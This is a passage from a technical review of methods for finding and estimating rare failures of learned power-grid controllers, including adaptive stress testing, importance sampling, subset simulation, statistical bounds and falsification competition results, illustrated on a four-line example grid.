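A learned controller may also act differently because the detailed simulator changes its inputs. Suppose the four-line controller estimates demand from the power that the generators produce, and the detailed simulator adds losses of 2%. At a demand of 93 MW, the controller's estimate is 94.9 MW, so it leaves the lines alone. The replay passes, but the same mistake still happens at demands between about 90.2 and 92.2 MW. The tester should search the surrounding conditions again instead of relying on one exact replay.

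### Searching with cheap and detailed simulators together

*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) turns that second search into a method. It first runs AST in a simpler simulator that needs less compute, where some of the failures found will be spurious. It then uses each failure as a demonstration for a neural-network adversary in the detailed simulator. The adversary starts near the end of the demonstrated run, only a few steps before the failure, and learns to cause a failure from there. Training then moves the starting point earlier, step by step. Because the adversary can depart from the demonstration, it may find a version of the failure that occurs in the detailed simulator even when an exact replay would not reproduce it.

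Other methods switch between simulators throughout the search. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, extend Bayesian optimisation in this way. They assume that the robustness score $r_i$ in simulator $i$ is a multiple of the score in the next cheaper one, plus a correction:

$$r_i(x) = \eta_i\, r_{i-1}(x) + \delta_i(x).$$

The number $\eta_i$ measures how strongly the scores are related, and the search calculates the correction $\delta_i$ from the runs. At each round, it estimates how much each possible run would reduce the uncertainty about the worst disturbance, and divides that by the run's computing time. If a detailed simulation takes twenty times as long as a simple one, the search chooses it only when its estimated reduction in uncertainty is at least twenty times as large.

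Shahrooei and colleagues report that this took less computation than using the detailed simulator alone on several control tasks, including simulated driving. Their algorithm records a counterexample whenever a score is negative, even in a less detailed simulator, so a tester would still have to confirm those runs in the most detailed one. The method will probably work less well for cascades than for driving. If a line trips in one simulator but stays in service in the other, the scores can suddenly diverge, and a constant multiple will not describe how they are related.

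*Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2022) uses reinforcement learning instead. Its search starts in the simulator that needs the least computation and changes simulators according to how much of the system's behaviour it has sampled reliably. It also lowers the reward for runs through familiar situations to favour unfamiliar ones.

Co-simulation links separate models, each with its own solver, into one simulation, so a tester can add detail only where it matters. Sitorus and colleagues modelled the engine, rudder and speed control of the ship under test but gave the attacking ships a simpler model without an engine. They could also replace the avoidance system without rebuilding the rest, which makes it easy to replay a run with a baseline avoidance system. But they did not report replaying their collisions in a more detailed simulator.

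The linked models in a co-simulation exchange data only at set times, so each one works with old information between exchanges. Some relays in COSMIC act after half a second. If a grid co-simulation exchanged data once a second, lines could trip in the wrong order, or a relay could act on an overload that had already ended. Rerunning the counterexample with a shorter interval between exchanges would show whether the cascade depends on that delay.

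## What random sampling misses, and how to estimate a cascade's probability

A confirmed counterexample shows an engineer what to fix, but not how often the failure would happen in service. The most direct way to estimate that is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws disturbances at random from the disturbance model and counts the failures.

In the four-line grid, the cascade that the controller causes has probability 0.00008. The chance that 1,000 random runs all miss it is

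$$(1 - 0.00008)^{1000} \approx 0.92.$$

A test of 1,000 episodes, like the one Meng and colleagues ran, would therefore usually give this controller a clean record.

The precision of the estimate follows from the same probability. If each run fails with probability $P$, the share of failures in $N$ runs has variance $P(1-P)/N$. Its relative standard error, the standard error divided by $P$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{P N}}.$$

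| Random runs | Cascades expected | Chance of seeing none | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 92% | 354% |
| 12,500 | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 125,000 | 10 | under 0.01% | 32% |
| 1,250,000 | 100 | practically zero | 10% |

Random sampling therefore needs 12,500 runs on average to produce the first cascade, and about 1.25 million to estimate the probability of a cascade with a 10% error. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, give the rule of thumb that estimating a probability of $10^{-r}$ with a 10% error takes $10^{r+2}$ samples. If each run simulated a month of grid operation and took 14 minutes, 1.25 million runs would take one processor about 34 years.

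### Why counting found failures does not give a probability

A directed search finds failures much faster than random sampling, but the share of its runs that fail mostly reflects how strongly the search was steered toward failures. In the four-line grid, the adversary made one run in 44 fail without changing how often the grid would fail in service.

Counting distinct counterexamples doesn't help either. Triples make up almost 99% of the dangerous outage sets that Rezaei and colleagues found on the Polish grid, but contribute less than 1% of the risk. In their model, a line fails about once a year and stays out for an hour, so the probability that a given line is out is roughly 0.0001. A third outage therefore makes a set thousands of times less likely. Risk also varies widely among the pairs, since sets that include one particular branch account for 29% of the total risk.

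Adding up the probabilities of the failures found, as long as they don't overlap, gives only a lower bound on the total probability of failure. If AST returns only the loss of line 1 with demand between 92 and 94 MW, the bound is 0.00002. The true probability of the controller's mistake is four times as high, because losing any of the other three lines has the same effect.

Random Chemistry could estimate the total risk because it also estimated how many outage sets it had not found. This works when the possible failures form a finite list of such sets. With a learned controller, a failure may also depend on the exact demand and the timing of each event, so there is no obvious finite list.

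### Importance sampling

Importance sampling keeps the speed of a directed search and corrects for its bias. The tester draws disturbances from a *proposal*, a second distribution $q$ that makes failures common, and then weights each failing run by how much the proposal exaggerated it. The correction comes from multiplying and dividing by $q$:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_{\mathbf{x}\ \text{fails}} p(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{\mathbf{x}\ \text{fails}} \frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})}\, q(\mathbf{x}).$$

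The last expression is an average over runs drawn from $q$, in which a failing run counts as its weight $w(\mathbf{x}) = p(\mathbf{x})/q(\mathbf{x})$ and any other run counts as zero. The estimate from $N$ runs is therefore

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(\mathbf{x}_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{\mathbf{x}_i\ \text{fails}\}.$$

For the four-line grid, suppose the proposal forces an outage in step 1 in half the runs and draws demand evenly from 90 to 115 MW. The fatal band is 2 MW wide, so demand lands in it 8% of the time. (The weights below assume that demand is also evenly spread within the band under the disturbance model.)

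| Event | Disturbance model | Proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line fails in step 1 | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.008 |
| Demand is between 92 and 94 MW | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.00008 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The cascade now appears in 4% of runs, and multiplying by each run's weight of 0.002 gives the correct probability, 0.00008. Because every such run has the same weight, the relative standard error is $\sqrt{0.96/(0.04N)}$, which falls to 10% at 2,400 runs. Monte Carlo needs about 520 times as many runs to reach the same error.

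A proposal reduces the number of runs needed only for failures that it makes common. This proposal leaves the step 2 outages at their usual rate, so 2,400 runs would contain only about three double outages outside the band, too few for a useful separate estimate of that failure's probability.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems*, derive a simple condition for when importance sampling beats Monte Carlo. The variance of the estimate is

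$$\frac{w_0 P - P^2}{N},$$

where $w_0$ is the average weight of a failing run, with failures averaged according to how often they really occur. Monte Carlo has the same formula with $w_0 = 1$. Importance sampling is therefore more precise if $w_0$ is below 1, and less precise if it is above 1. In the example, $w_0$ is 0.002.

A perfect proposal would draw only failing runs, each in proportion to its true probability, so that every weight equals $P_{\text{fail}}$. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, point out that a single run would then give the exact answer, but constructing this proposal requires already knowing $P_{\text{fail}}$.

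Importance sampling is hard to use on long runs. Suppose a tester simulates a month of 8,640 steps and raises the chance of an outage at each step from 0.001 to 0.01. A typical run then has 86 outages instead of 9, and its weight is around $10^{-52}$. The average weight over all possible runs is still 1, so almost the whole average comes from runs that the tester will almost never draw. Forcing one or two outages within a short window avoids most of the problem.

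### When the proposal leaves out a failure

Guo and colleagues require a proposal distribution to give every possible cascade a positive probability. Otherwise, the estimate can look precise but be badly wrong.

Suppose a tester believes that only heavy demand is dangerous, and so uses a proposal that never draws demand below 95 MW. Apart from that cutoff, demand follows the disturbance model, under which it exceeds 95 MW 90% of the time. The proposal also forces an outage in step 1 in half the runs and, independently, an outage in step 2 in half the runs.

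A quarter of the runs have two outages and fail. After 1,000 runs, the tester has about 250 failures and an estimate of 0.0000108, with a standard error of only 5.5%. The true probability is 0.000092, more than eight times as high. The controller's mistake never appears in the runs, because the proposal excludes the band where it happens. The standard error doesn't reflect this omission, because it depends only on the variation among the sampled runs, and running more simulations would reduce it further.

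A common safeguard is to draw some runs from the original disturbance model. If one run in ten comes from that model, the estimate is correct on average, but 1,000 runs still have less than a 1% chance of containing the controller's cascade. Almost every tester would therefore get an estimate that is too low. In the rare case that the cascade does appear, its weight of 10 raises the estimate above 0.01, which is more than 100 times too high.

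That tenth works better if it comes from the earlier proposal, which spread demand evenly over the whole range. The cascade would then appear about four times in 1,000 runs, with a weight of 0.02 each time. Four cascades give a rough estimate, but the tester would at least know about the controller's mistake.

### Splitting a rare cascade into likelier steps

Splitting needs no proposal. It reaches a rare failure through a series of intermediate levels, each fairly likely once a run has reached the one before. If the levels are $F_1, F_2, \ldots, F_T$ and the last is the failure itself, then

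$$P_{\text{fail}} = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_T \mid F_{T-1}).$$

For a cascade, the levels might be the loss of 2, 5, 10 and 20 lines. The tester starts 1,000 runs and saves the simulator's state whenever a run loses its second line. The next 1,000 runs start from those saved states with fresh random numbers, and the tester repeats this for each later level. If a tenth of the runs reach the next level each time, the estimated probability of losing 20 lines is $0.1^4$, or 0.0001.

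If the samples were independent, reaching a 10% error would take about 3,600 runs per level, or 14,400 in total, compared with a million for Monte Carlo. The actual number is higher because the samples are not independent: many descend from the same few ancestors.

Restarting from a saved state helps only if something random can still happen afterward. If the simulator trips every overloaded line automatically, all copies of a cascade end the same way. *Subset simulation* instead varies the disturbances. It takes the runs that passed the current level, makes small random changes to their disturbances, and accepts or rejects each change so that the resulting disturbances still follow the disturbance model, restricted to those that pass the level. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) explains that the method usually sets its thresholds as it goes, so that between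 10% and 30% of the samples pass each one. If fewer pass, each level becomes a rare-event problem itself, and if more pass, the search needs too many levels.

Subset simulation can estimate extremely small probabilities. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) reports 100 runs on a test problem with a failure probability of $1.27 \times 10^{-10}$. The average estimate was $1.18 \times 10^{-10}$, but the individual estimates had a relative standard deviation of 74%, so a single run could easily be off by half. Each run used ten levels of 3,000 samples, while Monte Carlo would need about 14 billion samples for the same precision.

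Ansari, Mazhari and colleagues (2020), in *Short-Term Reliability Evaluation of Generating Systems Using Fixed-Effort Generalized Splitting*, applied a related method to a 24-node test system. They estimated the probability that generator failures would leave too little capacity to meet demand:

| Demand | Probability of a shortfall (Monte Carlo) | Evaluations, Monte Carlo | Evaluations, splitting |
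|---|---|---|---|
| 3,100 MW | 0.0054 | 21,500 | 23,000 |
| 2,900 MW | 0.000072 | 1,220,700 | 35,568 |
| 2,850 MW | 0.000035 | 3,250,800 | 34,238 |

Splitting did not reduce the number of evaluations for the most common event, but it needed about 95 times fewer than Monte Carlo for the rarest one shown here. Ansari and colleagues stopped Monte Carlo at a 10% error but don't report an error for splitting, so the comparison may not be at equal precision. The problem also suits splitting unusually well, because the score is the capacity still available and every lost generator moves it closer to failure. The study did not simulate the network or any cascade.

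### Cascades that skip the levels

A controller's mistake may lead to a cascade without passing through any intermediate level. Suppose a tester applies subset simulation to the four-line grid, with the line margin as the score. The first random batch will probably contain no cascade, and the runs with the lowest margins will be those with heavy demand. The runs selected at later levels will tend to have even heavier demand, and then heavy demand with one line lost.

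Once the level requires a margin below 8 MW, a run that has lost one line needs a demand above 96 MW to pass. The fatal band ends at 94 MW, and demands between 94 and 96 MW don't meet the level, so a method that changes demand by less than 2 MW at a time can't reach the band from above 96 MW. It will find double outages, but its estimate will be at most about 0.000012, roughly an eighth of the true total.

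*The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) also warns that this gradual approach to failure can go wrong on some constructed problems. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with adaptive importance sampling for systems with several separate failure regions. For the four-line grid, a simpler remedy is to redraw demand completely from time to time. When a line is out, 2% of these redraws would land in the band.

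Splitting from saved states has a milder version of the problem. If losing one line makes the controller black out the town in a single step, the run crosses all the remaining levels at once. The estimate is still correct on average, but the method finds that failure no more often than random sampling does. Levels that describe the route to the mistake would help, such as "a line is out" followed by "the controller is close to opening another", but the tester has to suspect the mistake before choosing them.

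### Importance sampling on test grids

Guo and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole cascades. In their simulator, each line can fail at every stage, with a probability that depends on the current state of the grid. Their *sequential* version multiplies each probability by a factor $\eta$, up to a maximum, and updates the run's weight after every stage.

With $\eta = 1.5$ on a 300-node test grid, 2,000 runs of the sequential method gave nearly the same estimates as 50,000 Monte Carlo runs for blackouts of up to 1,000 MW. Monte Carlo found no blackouts above 1,000 MW, while the sequential method found some as large as 1,400 MW, with an estimated probability near $10^{-8}$.

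That last figure is much less certain than the estimates below 1,000 MW, which agreed with Monte Carlo. One run with a weight of 0.00002, out of 2,000 runs, is enough to produce it, and another sample might contain a likelier route to a blackout of the same size. Monte Carlo could not check this estimate because its runs produced no blackouts that large.

The choice of $\eta$ involves a trade-off. With $\eta = 2$, the method reached blackouts of over 2,000 MW but gave less precise estimates than Monte Carlo for blackouts under 600 MW.

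Guo and colleagues also tested a provincial grid in China with 1,122 nodes and a load of 52,000 MW. The table compares the variance of the estimated probabilities, with 2,000 runs per estimate.

| Blackout larger than | Monte Carlo | Sequential importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | $5.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $7.8 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 2,000 MW | $5.6 \times 10^{-8}$ | $4.1 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 3,000 MW | $9.6 \times 10^{-9}$ | $4.8 \times 10^{-10}$ |
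| 4,000 MW | no blackouts found | $4.3 \times 10^{-10}$ |

The sequential method was worse for the smallest of these blackouts, slightly better at 2,000 MW and 20 times better at 3,000 MW.

It helps most when a cascade contains many random failures, because each one adds another factor of $\eta$. The four-line controller's cascade contains only one, since the controller's action and the two trips that follow are automatic. Setting $\eta = 1.5$ would therefore only raise the cascade's probability from 0.00008 to 0.00012, and reducing the error to 10% would still take over 800,000 runs. A tester would have to alter the distribution of demand as well.

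*Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gain can be small. It examines a common fault in which protection opens one of a line's three phases and recloses it a fraction of a second later. The grid usually recovers, but the disturbance occasionally leaves a distant line or transformer overloaded.

They used a 240-node model of the western US grid. A detailed simulation takes about half a minute per simulated second, so they fitted a simplified model to a set of detailed runs and sampled from that instead. They chose the proposal distribution with the *cross-entropy method*, using 20 rounds of 250 simulations. After each round, the method shifted the proposal towards the faulted lines and interruption lengths in the 25 worst cases. They then fixed the proposal and drew a fresh batch of samples to estimate the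 cascade's probability.

The events in the table are defined by total overload time, added up over all monitored lines within ten seconds of the fault.

| Total overload time | Probability, importance sampling | Probability, Monte Carlo | Hours, importance sampling | Hours, Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than 0 s | 0.0560 | 0.0561 | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| more than 0.5 s | 0.0263 | 0.0264 | 2.0 | 8.8 |
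| more than 5 s | 0.0077 | 0.0079 | 5.5 | 12.6 |
| more than 10 s | 0.0027 | 0.0029 | 7.9 | 15.4 |

Importance sampling took between a fifth and half as long as Monte Carlo, but it used smaller batches, so the estimates were not equally precise. At the lowest and highest thresholds, each Monte Carlo run reduced the uncertainty more than each importance-sampling run did. A run took about the same time with either method, so Monte Carlo would have been faster at those thresholds for equal precision. Almada and colleagues attribute the uneven benefit to the proposal's learning method, which always favoured the worst cases overall, regardless of the threshold used for the final estimate.

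Both methods sampled from the simplified model, so their close agreement does not validate it. In tests on 25 lines left out of the fitting, the model's average error in the state of the grid was about 10% one second after the line reclosed. The probability estimates covered faults on 329 lines. Small errors near an overload limit could change the probabilities considerably, and more sampling would not correct those errors.

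Neither study included a learned controller. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, describes a link to most-likely-failure analysis. Physicists call the most probable route to a rare event its *instanton*, and adaptive importance sampling can be understood as concentrating samples around such routes. A tester could likewise use the failures that AST finds as starting points for a proposal distribution, while spreading some runs more widely.

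### Letting a learned model guide the sampling

Building a good proposal also takes simulations. Many methods first fit a fast substitute for the simulator, called a *surrogate*, then use it to build the proposal, and finally run new simulations for the estimate. Renganathan and Booth object that this wastes most of the simulations used for fitting, so their method uses the same runs for all three purposes. A Gaussian process predicts how likely each untried disturbance is to cause a failure, and the method draws its next runs mainly from the most likely ones. It aims to use hundreds of simulations instead of thousands.

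They note that an earlier Gaussian-process method could miss an isolated failure region if its first samples were not varied enough. Their method guards against this by mixing the original distribution into its sampling, and they prove that the estimate approaches the true probability as the number of simulations grows. But the proof does little to guarantee an accurate estimate from a few hundred simulations when the failure is as rare as the one in the four-line grid.

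In *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method*, Breaz, Munoz Zuniga and colleagues (2026) handle problems with many inputs by looking for the combinations of inputs that affect the result most. They warn that poor early models can bias everything that follows, and suggest checking these models on data left out of the fitting. This check would not catch the fault in the four-line grid if the data were the six evenly spaced trials used earlier, because a model could predict each one from the other five and still miss the band.

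Extrapolating from ordinary runs to failures can give a wrong failure probability, even in a system without a controller. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) estimated the probability that a soil slope would collapse. Importance sampling gave 0.00091, with an interval from 0.00065 to 0.0012. A surrogate fitted only to ordinary Monte Carlo samples gave 0.0016, and a standard curve fitted to the same samples gave 0.0024. Adding samples from the failure region to the fitting data lowered the surrogate's estimate to about 0.0007, which is inside the interval.

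It is safer to use a learned model as a *control variate*. The tester trains a classifier to flag disturbances that are likely to cause a failure, then works out how often it raises a flag under the disturbance model. This takes little compute because it doesn't require the simulator. If an ordinary random sample contains a higher share of flagged cases than that rate, it probably contains too many failures as well, so the tester adjusts the estimated failure probability downwards.

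*Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) shows that, for rare failures, this multiplies the variance by about

$$1 - \text{recall} \times \text{precision}.$$

Recall is the share of failures that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flags that are correct. With a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.8, the variance falls to 28% of its original value. A useless classifier doesn't reduce the variance, but it doesn't bias the estimate either, as long as the tester trains it on separate data and fixes the size of the adjustment beforehand.

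Even with this classifier, estimating a failure probability of one in a million with a 10% error would still take 28 million runs, compared with 100 million for Monte Carlo.

### What random sampling does better

Monte Carlo sampling does not depend on a score, a proposal distribution or a guess about where failures lie. If the simulator and the disturbance model are right, its estimate is correct on average, whatever the shape of the failure region. The band between 92 and 94 MW caused errors in the local search, the Gaussian process and subset simulation, but random sampling hits it, on average, as often as it would occur in service.

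For rare failures, the relative standard error of the estimated probability is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures seen, so 100 failures give an error of about 10% and 25 give about 20%. This holds however many random inputs each run has. If the sample contains no failures, the tester can still calculate an upper bound on the probability.

Random runs are also easy to reuse. If a tester changes the definition of failure from a single overload to the loss of a fifth of demand, they can recount the same runs, whereas a search guided by the old definition might have to start over. Because the runs are independent, 1,000 processors could finish those 34 years of simulation in under two weeks.

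A random sample can be too small to estimate the failure probability precisely and still be large enough to reveal a bad estimate. The tester who ignored demand below 95 MW estimated a failure probability of 0.0000108. At that rate, 125,000 random runs should contain one or two failures, but they would actually contain about eleven. In most of those, the controller would open a line at around 93 MW.

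## What a search that finds nothing leaves open

Random sampling can also show that a search has wrongly found a grid safe. *Adversarial optimization leads to over-optimistic security-constrained dispatch, but sampling can help* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) describes an experiment on a 14-node grid. An adversary searched for damaging line outages, alternating with an optimiser that adjusted the *dispatch* (each generator's planned output and voltage) to withstand them. The final dispatch stayed within its limits in all ten of the adversary's outage scenarios. But when Dawson and Fan tried a million random scenarios, 17.7% were worse than any of the ten.

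An operator who saw only the ten scenarios would have thought the grid was secure. Twenty random scenarios would almost certainly have revealed the problem, which is so common that the chance of all 20 missing it is about 2%.

The experiment tested a fixed dispatch, so no learned controller reacted to the outages. It counted a violation of a voltage or power limit as a failure, whether or not a cascade would have followed.

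### How the adversary got stuck

Dawson and Fan's adversary could weaken each line gradually, as in the method by Donti and colleagues. It followed the slope of a score combining the damage and the likelihood of the outages, and stopped when no small change made the score worse for the grid. This point is a *local optimum*, and a much worse scenario may lie further away.

They illustrate this with the function

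$$U(x) = x^4 - 0.5x^3 - x^2,$$

which has one low point at $x = -0.544$, where its value is −0.13, and a deeper one at $x = 0.919$, where its value is −0.52. A search that starts below zero and only moves downhill stops at the shallower point.

Starting from ten scenarios did not solve the problem, because the optimiser had fitted the dispatch to those ten. Good results on them were therefore weak evidence of how the dispatch would perform in others.

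Dawson and Fan's remedy is to sample scenarios instead of climbing to the nearest worst one. For a dispatch $x$, their method draws an outage scenario $y$ with probability proportional to

$$p_0(y)\,e^{S(x,y)},$$

where $p_0(y)$ is how likely the outages are and $S(x,y)$ measures the damage. Each step follows the slope but adds random noise, and an acceptance rule keeps the samples in the right proportions. The noise lets the search leave a local optimum and collect different kinds of failure.

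With the same amount of computation, this produced a dispatch that cost more on average but was much more robust. None of the million random scenarios was worse than the worst one the method predicted. Single outages caused about a ninth as many violations as before, and quadruple outages about an eleventh. The method took 142 seconds on the 14-node grid and 24 minutes on a 57-node one. Dawson and Fan left larger grids for future work.

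A noisy search can still miss some kinds of failure. In the four-line grid, it could spend a long time at heavy demand before reaching the fatal band.

### What unlimited runs would guarantee

Some search methods, including the tree search in AST, have been proved to succeed if run forever. Lee and colleagues describe another such guarantee for rapidly exploring random trees, which grow a tree of simulated states towards randomly chosen targets. With infinitely many samples, the tree can reach any state that the system can reach.

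A tester can't use these guarantees to decide when to stop. Suppose line 1 of the four-line grid has failed and the tester draws demands evenly from 90 to 115 MW. The fatal band covers 8% of that range, so 36 trials are enough for a 95% chance of hitting it. If the band were 0.02 MW wide, the same chance would take about 3,700 trials. A tester who has found nothing doesn't know how wide the band is, or whether there is one.

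### What a clean random sample proves

A finite number of random runs can still give a guarantee. If each run fails with probability $P$, the chance that $N$ independent runs all pass is $(1-P)^N$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest failure probability that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

$$(1-P)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad P \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

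By the *rule of three*, a tester who sees no failures in 1,000 runs can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.003. Confidence here means that if the true probability were 0.003 or higher, all 1,000 runs would pass at most 5% of the time. The same reasoning works when some runs fail. For example, one failure in 1,000 runs gives an upper bound of about 0.0047.

The rule is much tighter than the general-purpose bound that Corso and colleagues give, which is based on Hoeffding's inequality and holds for any bounded quantity. After 1,000 clean runs, that bound shows only that the failure probability is below 0.043. Lowering it to 0.003 would take about 205,000 clean runs.

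Even the tighter bound is often too weak for certification. In the four-line grid, the bound of 0.003 is about 33 times the true failure probability. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites a threshold for aircraft of $10^{-9}$ failures per flight hour. Showing that a system meets this threshold by the rule of three would require three billion simulated hours without a failure.

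A bound per run also has to be converted into a failure rate in service. If each run represents a month of operation, a bound of 0.003 allows one failure every 28 years on a single grid, or one every three or four months across 100 similar grids.

### Why the rule does not apply to an adaptive search

The rule of three requires independent runs drawn from the disturbance model. A search breaks both conditions, because it uses the result of one run to choose the next and tries some disturbances more often than the model would generate them.

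Suppose a tester fixes the loss of line 1 and lets a search choose the demand. The search moves towards 115 MW and makes 1,000 runs near it, all of which pass. The rule would put the failure probability after that outage below 0.003, but the true figure is about 0.023, mostly because demand falls in the fatal band 2% of the time. Independent draws of demand would almost certainly have produced a failure within 1,000 runs, but the search's runs were all near 115 MW, so together they provide little more information than a single run.

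A search that finds no failures can be stronger evidence than a random sample that finds none, if the search's score guides it towards failures. But you can't tell from the number of runs alone whether the score does this, so no simple formula converts the length of the search into a probability of failure.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the same problem in programs that generate test inputs for software. It points to ecology, where researchers who sample more heavily near a rare plant correct for this with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each observation by one divided by its chance of being included in the sample. To use this estimator in a grid search, the tester would need to know how likely the search was to try each disturbance, and that probability is rarely available.

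A simpler solution is to finish the search and then run a separate batch of random tests. The rule applies to that batch as long as the tester freezes the controller before running it. If engineers retrain the controller until it passes those same 1,000 runs, the batch is no longer independent evidence, just as Dawson and Fan's ten scenarios could not test a dispatch that had been fitted to them.

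### Bounds that trust a fitted model

Another approach is to fit a model of the score and calculate how much of the input range could still fail. In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) note that most search methods offer no conclusion when the budget runs out without a failure. They developed the Part-X method for this case, and the ARCH-COMP organisers also tested it.

Part-X uses the Gaussian process for each region to estimate the lowest and highest plausible scores there. It classifies a region as safe if the lowest plausible score is above zero, and as failing if the highest is below zero. It splits uncertain regions and tests them further. It then uses the classified regions to estimate the share of inputs that would fail.

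The method assumes only that the score is continuous within small regions, but its estimate after a limited number of runs depends on the fitted models. In the four-line grid, the Gaussian process fitted to six evenly spaced demands predicted a margin of at least 8 MW everywhere between 90 and 95 MW, so the whole region would count as safe by this criterion. In the competition, Part-X started with 20 samples. Twenty random samples would all miss the fatal band about 19% of the time.

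The competition results reported by Khandait and colleagues show that an estimated failure rate of zero can be wrong. One requirement was that a car must stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. With fixed inputs, random sampling found a violation after 74 simulations on average, so about one input in 74 fails. Part-X also found violations in all ten runs, yet its 95% interval for the share of inputs that fail was zero to zero. This is probably because the score jumps at a gear change, while Part-X's model is designed for scores that change gradually.

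It made a similar error on the minimum gap between the five cars. Across the two input formats, it found violations in 19 of 20 runs but again put the upper bound at zero. A tester can catch this contradiction only when the search finds a failure.

### A bound for importance sampling

The usual standard error for importance sampling can be far too small when the proposal leaves out a failure. A bound from April 2026 allows for this. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share $\alpha$ of the runs from a distribution concentrated on suspected failures, and the rest from the original disturbance model. No run can then have a weight above

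$$W_{\max} = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

Let $\bar Z$ be the importance-sampling estimate from $N$ runs and $\hat V$ the variance of the weighted results. With confidence $1-\beta$, the failure probability is at most

$$\bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\,W_{\max}.$$

The last term covers failures the sample may have missed. It grows when fewer runs come from the original model, because a missed failure could then have a larger weight.

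The bound holds only if the runs are independent, the tester can calculate both probability densities, and the weights have a known maximum. The search for suspected failures therefore has to end before the sampling for the bound begins.

Dietrich and colleagues tested their bound on a simulated drone with a failure probability of about 0.0137. After a million runs, the bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from random sampling. The region they identified as dangerous missed some of the failures, but the bound still held because 85% of the runs came from the original model. On a car-braking problem, their bound approached the true probability much faster than the one from random sampling as the number of runs grew.

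It is less useful when no run fails. The table shows the upper bounds, at 95% confidence, after 1,000 runs without a failure.

| Method | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Rule of three, all runs random | 0.003 |
| Importance sampling, half the runs from the disturbance model | 0.017 |
| Hoeffding's inequality, all runs random | 0.043 |
| Importance sampling, a tenth of the runs from the disturbance model | 0.086 |

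The last row also roughly describes the tester who ignored demand below 95 MW but drew one run in ten from the disturbance model. That tester's estimate was usually too low. The new bound would hold, but it would be almost a thousand times the true value.

### What no bound covers

These bounds apply only to runs that the tester's setup can produce. A search over outages and demand in the four-line grid does not include faulty meters. If a meter reads 5% low, the controller will open a line at an actual demand of about 98 MW, and no number of runs with accurate meters will show this.

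They also assume that the simulator and the disturbance model are accurate. He and colleagues warn that differences between simulation and reality can lead to serious underestimates of risk. Suppose hot weather lowers the limit of each line in the four-line grid from 40 to 38 MW. The grid then cannot survive losing one line when demand is above 114 MW, but a simulator that keeps the limit at 40 MW will report every such run as safe, and more runs would tighten the bound without correcting this error.

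Some disturbances also respond to the controller, and He and colleagues distinguish these from conditions it does not affect, such as weather. They suggest treating the responsive disturbances as an adversary that acts within realistic limits. For example, Swissgrid's market participants could react to a new pricing rule in ways that make the autopilot overshoot.

Finally, a bound applies only to the version of the controller that was tested. Retraining can introduce mistakes in situations that the old version handled well. Rerunning old counterexamples will show whether the known faults are gone, and differential AST can search for situations where the new version does worse than the old. Neither method extends the old bound to the new controller, which needs its own random test.

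### Where formal verification stops

Formal verification covers every case in a mathematical model, including the narrow bands that sampling can miss. A proof for the four-line grid would have to hold at 93 MW, so the attempt would fail and could return that demand as a counterexample. On larger systems, Lee and colleagues note that verification often requires simplified models or covers only parts of the system. If an automated prover finds no proof, the requirement may still hold. He and colleagues add that cautious approximations can make a safe system impossible to prove safe. Tools for verifying neural networks are improving, and *VNN-COMP 2025 Report* (Kaulen and colleagues, 2025) describes the sixth round of a competition that compares them on standard problems. But a proof for a grid has to cover more than the neural network, and it does not cover errors in the grid model.

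### Reporting the budget and a random baseline

A report that a search found no failures means little unless it gives the number of simulations run. In the ARCH-COMP results, for example, ten unsuccessful attempts used up to 15,000 simulations for most tools.

Even this can leave out part of the effort. Khandait and colleagues note that some tools need tuning for each experiment, which can take a lot of time. FlexiFal's developers, for example, chose two of its settings by trial and error. A tester should report such preliminary runs, along with the input format, the range of each disturbance and the lowest score reached. For the four-line grid, that report would show that the lowest margin was 1.7 MW and that most of the search's runs were at heavy demand.

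A random search with the same budget shows whether the guided search was effective. ARIsTEO, one of the competition tools, searches a fast approximation of the system and checks the results on the original. With free inputs, it found no violations in ten attempts at each of two requirements that limit a car's speed while the engine turns slowly. Random sampling found violations of both in every attempt, after averages of 251 and 185 simulations. Without that comparison, the ARIsTEO result could have looked like evidence of safety.

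### Using several algorithms

Different algorithms miss different failures. The table shows how many of ten attempts with fixed inputs succeeded, with the average number of simulations in brackets. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning and rewards inputs that help cause the violation.

| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ForeSee | CRLFal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car stays below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds | none | none | 8 (473) | 10 (31) |
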